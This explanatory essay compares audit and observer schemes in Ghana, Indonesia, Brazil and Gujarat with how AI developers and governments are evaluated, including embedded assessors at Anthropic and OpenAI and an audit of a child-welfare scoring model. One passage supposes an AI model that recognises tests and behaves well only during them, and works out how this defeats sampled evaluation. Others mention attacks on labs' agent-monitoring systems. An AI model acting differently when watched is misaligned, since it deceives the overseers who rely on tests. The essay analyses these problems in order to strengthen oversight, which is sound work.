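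Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2017) found in *Electoral Fraud or Violence* that parties moved fraud to unobserved polling stations in their strongholds, where they had the local networks to organise it. In competitive areas they moved violence instead, which takes less organisation.

The detailed figures show less displacement in strongholds than Hanson's description, "very large", suggests. In their *Online Appendix* (2016), Asunka and colleagues report that 7% of unobserved polling stations in strongholds had abnormally high turnout when observer coverage was low, and 10% when it was high. That difference could easily be chance, and average turnout at those stations barely changed.

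The appendix also gives a net effect for observed and unobserved stations combined. Turnout, which ballot stuffing inflates, was 5.6 points lower at medium coverage than at unobserved stations in low-coverage constituencies. At high coverage it was only 2.5 points lower, which could be due to chance, and in strongholds there was no clear net effect at either level. More observers therefore did not reliably reduce fraud. In competitive constituencies, voter intimidation rose by 11 points at medium coverage and 5 at high. Every constituency had some observers, so they influenced the baseline too.

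Ghana still needed election observers after it introduced machines that identified voters biometrically. The machines were more than twice as likely to fail where no observer was present, according to a summary of the research grant on Grantome. Places where the machines failed also had more fraud. An automatic log of an AI system's actions might have the same weakness if nobody comes to check that it is running.

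The observers may also have influenced politicians long after election day. Ofosu, who helped run the 2012 experiment, found that members of parliament from intensely monitored constituencies spent 19 percentage points more of their local development funds over their terms, mostly on public works. Ofosu suspected that they expected observers at the next election too and thought they would have to earn their votes. Ofosu tested this with a minimal check, a letter telling 30 of the 60 members to expect heavy monitoring in 2016. Those members spent about 5 percentage points more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

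### Auditing every road, or a few towns by lottery

If misconduct moves to unchecked places, the obvious remedy is to check everywhere. Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) came close to testing this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road, typically with about $8,800 of public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before building began that the auditors would definitely come.

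To measure theft, engineers dug core samples from the finished roads, priced the materials with local suppliers and asked villagers what wages they had received. They compared the resulting cost estimate with the village's accounts. Olken also built test roads to allow for materials that disappear in honest construction. On average, 24% of the reported spending was missing.

Raising audit coverage 25-fold, from 4% to 100%, cut the share of money that went missing by 8 percentage points, or less than a third. Almost 20% of the money still went missing in villages where officials knew that auditors were coming.

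The auditors' scores tended to agree with the engineers', so the auditors were not simply corrupt. They reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were bad paperwork, such as irregular ledgers or tenders that did not follow the rules, which does not prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare anyway. The more realistic threat was exposure to voters, because the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Olken estimates that audits brought missing spending down to 6% in villages where the head faced re-election within two years.

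Some of the misconduct also changed form. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who had worked on it, and in audited villages relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have a paid job on the project. The average household had a 30% chance of having one. Olken concedes that relatives might be more reliable workers, but people with many other social ties in the village saw no similar increase, and relatives of village officials were more likely to be in the better-paid jobs.

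The road auditors worked for the state, but Olken also tested something closer to outside accountability. He invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in some villages the villagers also received anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, and villagers returned about 140 forms per meeting, but overall, missing spending did not measurably fall.

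The invitations reduced theft from wages but not from materials, which made up about three-quarters of the cost. A villager knows whether she was paid, but she can't easily tell how much gravel is in the road and has less reason to spend time finding out. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, because village officials tended to give them to their supporters. The bias in the invented ministry's scores is more like missing gravel than missing wages, because the people it affects can't easily detect it.

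Brazil tried much thinner coverage. In 2003 its federal comptroller's office began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending each a team of 10 to 15 auditors for a week or two. It posted their reports online and passed them to prosecutors and the police. By early 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. A municipality's chance of selection averaged 1.3% in any one lottery and ranged from 8.6% to 26.4% over a mayor's term, depending on the state.

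Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. Both groups had faced the same odds of being selected in the audit lottery, so the 8% measures only the lasting effect of an earlier audit. The lottery itself may have deterred mayors everywhere, but this comparison cannot measure that effect.

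Brazil's mayors had to guess their odds of being audited, because the office held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others. Had they known the odds, an audit a few years earlier should not have changed their behaviour. Avis and colleagues think that mayors raised their guess after an audit in their own town or nearby. In municipalities with local media, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%. They also recount a story from an activist's blog that when the radio announced one mayor's arrest in 2010, the mayor of a neighbouring town left in a small plane.

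For those mayors, an audit raised the chance of later legal action by 20%. In the model that Avis and colleagues fitted to their data, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption. Making those consequences a tenth more severe reduces corruption in the model by about as much as making an audit a tenth more likely.

The most direct test of coverage in Brazil was an experiment by the comptroller's office, which Avis and colleagues summarise. In May 2009 the office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. The effect per point of extra coverage was roughly three times as large as in Indonesia, though the comparison is very rough because the two studies measured different things. The deterrence condition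 would lead us to expect a larger effect in Brazil, because auditors there found far more outright corruption than bad paperwork, and police and prosecutors used what they found.

Audits in Brazil made neighbouring governments more honest, while fraud in Ghana moved to areas near the ones being observed. The likely reason is who controlled the neighbouring areas. A Ghanaian party operated in both the observed area and those around it, so it could redirect a van to an unobserved area within the hour. A Brazilian mayor cannot move his theft into another mayor's budget and can only learn from what happens to his neighbour.

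### Sampling AI systems

Polling stations are easy to sample because they are on a list and stay in one place for the day. In Ghana in 2008, no central office knew where the registration workstations would be from day to day, so Ichino and Schündeln drew from a list of electoral areas and left the observers to find the workstations. Where a government has no list of its AI systems, a watchdog could similarly pick departments at random from a public directory and investigate what each one uses. But software is much easier to hide than a queue of people waiting to register.

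There are so few frontier developers that listing them is easy and one team could visit them all. The difficulty is covering the many models, versions and internal uses inside each company.

Detecting bias by sampling individual decisions takes far more than 59 checks. Suppose the invented ministry's software flags 10% of claimants with local surnames and 15% of those with foreign ones. A watchdog would need to compare roughly 700 claimants from each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is not just chance. But unlike Indonesian roads, copies of the same software share the same faults, so if twenty agencies run one product with the same settings, an audit of one is close to an audit of all twenty.

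Misconduct would be most likely to shift from checked to unchecked activity where the same organisation runs both, as the parties did in Ghana. The ministry could take the fraud score out of the audited software and have a contractor calculate it, or keep the score and quietly lower the cut-off for stopping payments. A developer could clean up the version that auditors see and change the model a month later, or keep its riskiest uses inside the company. Risky work could also shift to developers with less than $500 million in revenue, which Illinois's audit requirement does not cover. All of this is easier when the organisation knows in advance what the auditors will look at, so a small watchdog should keep its choice of targets secret for as long as it can.

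Deterrence also does little about unintentional faults. Avis and colleagues found that Brazil's audits reduced corruption, but found no sign that they reduced ordinary mismanagement. A biased welfare score is often closer to mismanagement, because the ministry may never have checked it for bias. The threat of an audit might push the ministry to run its own test, but only if it suspects a problem and is able to test for it properly.

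The most awkward difference is that some AI models can recognise a test. Estimating from a sample only works if the checked cases behave like the unchecked ones. In Ghana's 2012 election, the fraud rate at observed polling stations was well under half the rate elsewhere, so an estimate from the observed stations alone would have been too low. The researchers could correct for this because they also had results from stations without observers.

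Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. It then fails only 0.5% of tests. The chance that 59 tests catch at least one failure drops from 95% to about 26%, and it would take 598 tests to restore the 95% chance. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests will catch a failure. The tester usually doesn't know how often the model recognises a test, so a clean result could mean that the model is safe or that it recognised the tests.

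More realistic tests would help, but testers would still have to guess how realistic they need to be. Olken's engineers didn't have this problem, because a finished road is the same whether or not anyone inspects it. The nearest equivalent for AI is a random sample from the records of what a system did for real users, but the company or ministry that runs the system holds those records.

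## What happens when the watched choose their watchers

Whoever holds a system's records can decide who sees them, and most audit rules also let the organisation under audit hire the auditor. An audit firm that wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to report what its client would like to read, so a country can have many audits that provide very little information.

### Pollution audits that cost less than the measurements

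The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India whose pollution regulator is responsible for about 20,000 plants. Inspections were not keeping those plants within pollution limits, so in 1996 the state's High Court ordered the ones most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to send a team for about a day in each of three seasons to sample the air and wastewater, and to report the results to both the plant and the regulator.

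The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and scientists, and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could deregister an auditor who filed false reports, and could cut off water and electricity to a plant that did not submit a report.

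None of this stopped plants from shopping for a cheap and lenient auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, and people in the trade told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about $800, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Industry had asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the regulator never followed them up.

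The researchers checked the auditors' reports using backchecks, in which someone else arrives unannounced and repeats a sample of the auditor's measurements, testing for the same pollutants at the same places. The backcheckers came from engineering colleges that never audited this class of plant, so none of the plants were their clients. Under the usual system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put the plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because much lower readings would have attracted attention.

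Advance notice may explain part of this gap. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, so some auditors may have honestly recorded unusually low emissions. But that wouldn't explain why audits cost less than the laboratory work. Nor would it explain what happened next, because plants under the new system also knew the dates.

### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to study all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly selected 233 of the plants for a new system in the 2009 and 2010 audits. These plants could no longer choose their auditor, and the researchers assigned one by lottery instead. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit. The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within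 a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat, but not which readings the colleges would choose.

In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. For each pollutant *p* they calculated

Δₚ = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of the backcheck readings.

They averaged this separately over six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of 0 means the auditor matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

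False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time, and comparisons within each firm showed more truthful reporting when the pool paid it than when a plant did. The improvement was therefore not just due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, excluding those that were also in a separate experiment with extra inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the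 regulator reserved those for readings far above the limit.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes made the difference, because every plant in the new system got all four. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, probably too few to detect anything but a huge effect. The lottery kept plants from dismissing strict auditors, the fee paid for the measurements, the backchecks made false reports riskier, and the bonus made true reports more profitable.

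Duflo and colleagues argue that good pay, backchecks and random assignment depend on one another. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take bribes. Backchecks do little if the plant still hires the auditor, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. An auditor chosen by lottery will still skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

There is some evidence about what the separate parts did. Doing the full work cost an auditor about $520 more than taking no measurements, while the new system paid about $420 more than the old, so the higher fee alone gave a dishonest auditor no reason to reform. A comparison between years suggests that the second-year bonus improved accuracy further, but the bonus was not randomly assigned.

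Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries, but the conflict of interest also exists outside India. They cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

More auditors volunteered for the new system than it had room for, which is the most encouraging detail for a country short of watchdogs. Gujarat already had people who could do honest audits, but the old market had been paying them not to. In January 2015 the regulator permanently changed its rules. It now assigns auditors at random and has their work double-checked, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study.

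### Governments that invite friendly observers

Election observers show the same fault without any fee. A government usually decides which international observers to invite, and some observers approve almost anything.

Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024), in *Zombies Ahead*, identified 141 bodies that observed national elections between 2000 and 2020 and sorted them by their willingness and ability to report fraud. High-quality monitors have both. They typically send large teams, follow the process from voter registration to the count, and check the official result with a quick count. Low-quality monitors, also called zombie monitors, have neither. They may send a few people only for election day, visit hardly any polling stations, and praise a fraudulent election before the polls close. A middle group has one quality without the other, such as newcomers who would report fraud but lack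 the skill to find it.

This coding requires some judgement. Sunn Bush and colleagues class the Southern African Development Community as a low-quality monitor, although it trains its observers and has a code of conduct. It has not signed the main international declaration of principles for observers, and its member states do not let it publish its missions' final reports. So a monitor's quality depends partly on whether its hosts control what it publishes.

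Low-quality monitors attended about 23% of the elections in the data in 2000 and 39% in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality monitors stayed fairly steady, and by the end of the period the two kinds attended about the same number.

Sunn Bush and colleagues found only limited evidence that less democratic governments were more likely to invite low-quality election monitors, which weakens the obvious explanation that autocrats use them to cover up fraud. Democratic South Africa and autocratic Zimbabwe, for example, both hosted the Southern African observers. Close ties to Russia were a better predictor, as was membership of a regional organisation made up mostly of autocracies. Ties to China made no difference. Russia began promoting friendly observers in the early 2000s, after Western-led missions had condemned several post-Soviet elections and protests had followed. These are correlations,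 and governments close to Russia may differ from others in many ways, but the pattern suggests that low-quality monitors spread partly because a powerful sponsor supplies them.

Ten organisations monitored Azerbaijan's parliamentary election in February 2020. The Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) concluded in a 42-page report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics, wrote ten pages and found the election competitive, open and free. A third group declared that the election had met the OSCE's standards.

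An approving report can weaken an honest critical one even if the approval contains no evidence. Suppose a voter thinks an election is as likely to be rigged as clean. She expects an honest observer to condemn 80% of rigged elections and, by mistake, 10% of clean ones. One condemnation raises the odds of fraud to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If a second observer, whom she believes to be equally competent and honest, then approves the election, she should multiply those odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, which lowers the probability to 64%. Another such approval lowers it to 28%, and she now thinks the election was probably clean.

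If she knew that the two approving observers approve everything, she would ignore them and stay at 89%. Governments can usually tell which observers are friendly, but voters often can't, especially when the observers have official-sounding names and include a former president. Some voters also prefer observers from their own region to Western ones. In Tunisia, the Arab League's observers raised public confidence in an election more than better observers from the European Union and the United States did.

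A protest also needs many people to conclude at the same time that something is wrong. Sunn Bush and colleagues cite research that found less mobilisation after elections where international observers disagreed than after elections where observers were more uniformly critical. Friendly observers can therefore help a government by disagreeing with the critical ones, even if they don't convince the public that the election was fair.

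If a university found that the fraud scores in the welfare example were biased, the ministry could likewise commission a consultancy to review the software's documentation, then announce that the software complied with international standards. Few claimants could tell that only the university had done any testing.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Frontier developers choose their outside evaluators too. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring evaluators, known as embedded assessors, into the company with access like an employee's. He compared the arrangement to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But those supervisors answer to a public authority, and the bank cannot remove them.

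Anthropic picked METR and gives its reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. It says evaluators should have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR raises its own money, and its list of updates reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, some of it for risk assessments.

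Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can cut parts of them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). In the first embedded assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

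METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and which conclusions depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is far better than silence, but METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement where another expert might disagree.

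Anthropic also pays Accenture to embed evaluators (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), an arrangement that looks more like Gujarat's old one. Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic writes that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic's share would be about $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR had just raised. Nothing suggests that Accenture will be a zombie monitor, but if it approved a practice that METR had criticised, the public would face conflicting verdicts, as voters in Azerbaijan did.

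OpenAI followed on 16 November, introducing four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI chose them, and each has its own agreement.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect faults such as deception and manipulation. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

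Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will get access to at least one of them. The most advanced models often start out that way, so the public would learn nothing from Transluce about the models it is least able to examine. The full findings do go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there too.

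Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), the team can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

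That last rule could matter a great deal. An embedded assessor is worth having because of sources like an engineer who mentions over lunch that her team skipped a test. Under these terms, either her employer has to confirm the story or Apollo has to prove it some other way. The rule does protect OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, which is a reasonable aim.

OpenAI can also affect when findings are published. In September it published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers. The same delay is harder to justify for a finding that the company broke a promise, since nobody can exploit that.

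Goodfire differs from the other three. Its researchers study the internal workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own staff, although they will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He considers the four good choices, but argues that the programme falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

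The talks that settled this were contentious. Both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence for evaluators, but two people familiar with the talks said both had sought significant control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have lab employees watch the embedded teams at work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

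### How the terms compare with Gujarat's

The table compares both Gujarat systems with METR's arrangement at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI.

| | Gujarat before | Gujarat reform | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, by lottery | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays | The plant, about $480 | A central pool, about $900 | METR; Anthropic supplies workspace and equipment | Transluce; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace |
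| Who repeats the measurements | Nobody | Engineering colleges, 20% of readings | Nobody, as far as is known | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Up to 50% more pay in the second year | None known | None |
| Who can cut the report | Nobody formally, but plants could agree its contents beforehand | Nobody | Anthropic | OpenAI |

METR and Transluce's funding is already closer to the reform than to the old system. They don't need fees from the companies they examine, so they don't have to offer reassuring findings to survive. Accenture is paid by the companies it examines, as the auditors that Illinois requires from 2028 will be unless somebody changes the payment model.

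But an evaluator can depend on a company for access as well as money. METR cannot assess a frontier developer's internal models without the developer's permission, and access to those models also helps it attract staff and donors. A company that disliked a report could invite a different evaluator the next year. Evaluators therefore have much the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. The incentive is weaker, though, because METR has several developers to work with and would lose its reputation if caught flattering one of them.

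Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant would generally have to step aside from auditing people she had lived with or dated. METR deserves some credit for publishing the facts that its critics use against it. Assigning evaluators by lottery would not do much about these ties, because the field is so small that any evaluator picked would probably have friends at the company too.

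Assigning evaluators by lottery would still take away the company's power to reward a lenient one. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Far fewer bodies can assess a frontier model, so the same evaluator would keep assessing the same few developers, but it would no longer need their goodwill to get its next assignment.

The missing backchecks may be the harder part to copy. In Gujarat, two people with the same equipment could measure the same chimney and compare numbers, but an AI evaluator's most important conclusions are often judgements about ambiguous evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. Without an agreed reading, nobody can calculate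 Δ or pay an evaluator for accuracy. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, because standards can't develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

Some parts of an AI assessment would be easy to backcheck. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same version of the model, or reread a sample of the same transcripts, without the first evaluator knowing which ones. At OpenAI, both METR and Apollo will look for misbehaviour that arises in training. If they examine enough of the same things, each could be a rough check on the other.

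### Experts who own shares

Brundage and colleagues published their proposals for auditing frontier developers in January 2026, before either company had embedded assessors. The group includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who stand to gain from more auditing, but its proposals on independence would restrict those organisations as well as the companies.

They want auditors to disclose all financial relationships with the companies they audit. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop for the auditor with the most lenient terms. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since 2002, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would be the closest equivalent to Gujarat's backchecks, especially if it also repeated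 some of the auditors' tests.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state how far it relied on the company's word, on a scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, which is about the best that anyone does now, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception. The researchers don't think the top two levels are feasible yet, so even a well-paid, randomly chosen auditor would still have to take a good deal on trust.

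Share ownership is a particular problem in this field. Many of the people who understand frontier models best learned about them at a frontier developer, which paid them partly in shares. Suppose a former employee still holds shares worth $2 million. If her audit of the company knocked 5% off its value, she would lose $100,000. Disclosure would warn readers of her interest but not remove it, and she might not be able to sell while the company is private. If she audited a competitor instead, she would have an incentive to be too harsh, because a damaging report could make her own shares worth more.

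Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding its equity is a sensible minimum. A strict industry-wide rule with long cooling-off periods would exclude many of the people METR hopes to recruit, and METR already has trouble filling specialised posts. Gujarat's researchers didn't face this trade-off, since their backcheckers had the skills and no stake in the plants. Until AI has more evaluators like them, the best available compromise may be a mixed team in which former employees explain where to look and colleagues with no shares decide what to report.

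### What an invitation can reveal

The best defence of invited evaluators is that they have found things no outsider could have found. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025, Anthropic shared its unredacted drafts and, at METR's request, further non-public evidence. Both the report and the review changed as a result. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

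No reader of a system card would have discovered those vulnerabilities, and an uninvited outsider testing a public product couldn't have reached the monitoring systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, so heavy redaction is not inevitable.

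METR can clearly find faults and has shown some willingness to publish them, so by the test that Sunn Bush and colleagues apply to election observers, it is very different from a zombie monitor. It is harder to distinguish from the middle group, which includes observers who can report fraud but go easy on their hosts. So far the published faults have mostly been ones that a company would want to know about and could fix. Outsiders have not yet seen a finding that a developer should halt a profitable model, which would be a much better test of both METR and the developer.

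Invited evaluators are therefore worth having for the problems they can fix, even under flawed terms. Relying on them to expose a company that doesn't want exposure is riskier. Transluce itself holds that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight. A company can also decline an evaluator, as Anthropic did in September when a leading British AI safety institute wanted to test its latest model, according to Ruberry's (2026) *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

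## Getting access to AI systems and publishing what is found

Evaluators can still learn something about a company's or ministry's software when they are turned away. How much they learn depends on whether they can get public documents, outputs from the running system, data on what happened to the people it was used to assess, or access to the model, its code and training data, and the staff who built it.

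### From public documents to the model itself

Public documents, such as laws, contracts and manuals, show what a system is supposed to do. In Colombia the NGO Fundación Karisma analysed Sisbén IV, an algorithm that classifies people for social programmes, without seeing its data or code, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard report. Work like that can show that the rules are unfair as written, but not how often the software misclassifies people.

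Researchers who can query a running system can experiment on it. The Indian studies of commercial face and speech recognition needed only this access. The services had performed well on Western test sets but did much worse on the Indian faces and voices the researchers sent them. The invented ministry's fraud score would be much harder to test this way, even if the ministry opened it to queries. A score like that usually draws on government registries, and a made-up claimant with a foreign surname would have no work history or tax record in them.

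Outcome data comes closest to measuring what claimants care about. LibTech India, a research group, analysed tens of millions of wage payments under India's rural employment guarantee, which pays workers through Aadhaar, the national identity system. It documented delays and rejections by caste. Such data can show that one group fares worse, but often cannot show whether the cause is the software, its input records or an official who overrules it.

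Auditors disagree about how much access to a system's internals helps an audit. Hartmann and colleagues agree with earlier research that found queries alone insufficient. They add that civil society depends on voluntary access and sometimes gets only documentation. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the AI black box "largely a myth". In their experience, an audit mostly requires attention to outcomes, not access to a model's weights (the numbers set during training). Their most detailed audit only partly supports this view.

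### What inside access revealed about a child-welfare model

In 2019 and 2020 Eticas audited a model that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country, which Eticas cannot name because of confidentiality. It did the audit for the country's family policy ministry, at the prompting of the international institution that had funded the system. The model combines 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including the census, criminal records and the child protection agency's files. Every month it produces priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with alerts for the 5% of children who have the highest scores.

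The model had an impressive headline figure, an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94. It predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates the child from the family, which happens to about 3 children in 1,000. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen child who enters the programme has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who doesn't. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. But the AUC covers every possible cut-off for alerts, and a caseworker needs to know how the model performs at the one in use. At that cut-off, the model detected 73% of the children who entered the programme and missed about one in four.

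Suppose those rates held for all 3.9 million children. About 11,700 of them would enter a separation programme, and alerts would go to 195,000. The model would flag 73% of the 11,700, or roughly 8,500, and miss about 3,200. Then

separated children among the alerts = 8,500 ÷ 195,000 ≈ 4.4%.

For each alert about a child who was later separated, there would be roughly 22 for children who were not. That is still nearly 15 times better than picking children at random, so the list could be useful. But a caseworker who hears that the model is "94 percent accurate" may disregard a child without an alert, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn against this mistake. Their claim that the rarity of separation inflates the AUC is not quite right, because the AUC compares one child from each group and the sizes of the groups don't affect it. Rarity does mean that most alerts will concern children who are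 never separated, which the AUC doesn't show.

The model's target was a more basic problem. Officials presented the score as a child's risk of vulnerability. The audit examined five possible measures of that risk and found that the developers chose separation because the model could predict it best, not because it came closest to a violation of the child's rights. Many children suffer severe abuse without ever entering a separation programme, because the programme is full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. So some of those 22 alerts may concern children who badly need help, and the 73% excludes every endangered child whom the agency has never separated.

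The findings needed very different kinds of access:

| Finding | What an outsider needed to establish it |
|---|---|
| Scores rose as parents' education and local income fell | Individual scores and family data |
| Indigenous children scored higher, although the model did not use indigenous status | Individual scores linked to indigenous status |
| The model missed about a quarter of separated children | Scores, the cut-off in use and later outcomes |
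| The developers chose the target because it was easy to predict | Development records or staff |
| Very rare traits, such as substance abuse by the mother (0.3% of cases), carried heavy weight | The model |
| The model scored 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the developers had left out of its training | Training data |

When the government announced the system, Eticas, then without inside access, warned publicly that it would work as a poverty detector, and the audit later confirmed this. The children's records also helped explain why citizens were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high-risk prediction. Many migrant children lack a national identification number, so a low score may only mean that the registries hold little information about the child.

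So Galdon Clavell and Magaard are right that an auditor can learn a lot without the weights, but outcome data alone would have misled them about the target. An outsider who compared scores with separations would have measured how well the model predicted separations, and might never have learned that the developers could have chosen other targets.

### An audit that the public cannot read

Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. A summary appeared only in 2026, without the country's name, so families there still cannot know that the findings concern their children. The same thing happened to Eticas's audit of a national system that matched more than 25,000 job seekers to vacancies.

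An unpublished audit can do some good. Eticas told the ministry to explain the real target to every user, to quote the detection rate instead of the AUC, and to handle the rare traits with fixed rules. The ministry could have done all of this without publishing the audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the suppressed audit "informed no one", which goes too far, since the ministry had at least received it. But they do not know whether the ministry adopted any of the recommendations, and they assume that the system is still scoring children.

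Secrecy also makes the published audits misleading as a group. Suppose outsiders audit ten systems and find serious faults in five. If the sponsors release all five clean reports but only one of the bad ones, a reader would conclude that about one system in six has serious faults, when the true figure is one in two.

Medicine had a similar problem with drug trials. In 2005 the editors of medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been entered in a public register in advance. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite research on large, publicly funded trials of heart treatments, which found that 57% reported a positive outcome before registration became mandatory and 8% did afterwards. Other changes in the trials may explain part of the drop. If each AI audit were entered in a public register before it started, outsiders could at least see which reports never appeared.

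Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to write publication into the contract before there are any findings to suppress. This is sensible, but it could make organizations less willing to give access. The ministry gave Eticas the records of 3.9 million children under a confidentiality agreement, and it might have refused if it had known that the results would be public. A funder can overcome that reluctance by making its money depend on publication, but a watchdog with nothing to offer has no way to do so.

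### A funder, a refusal and a court

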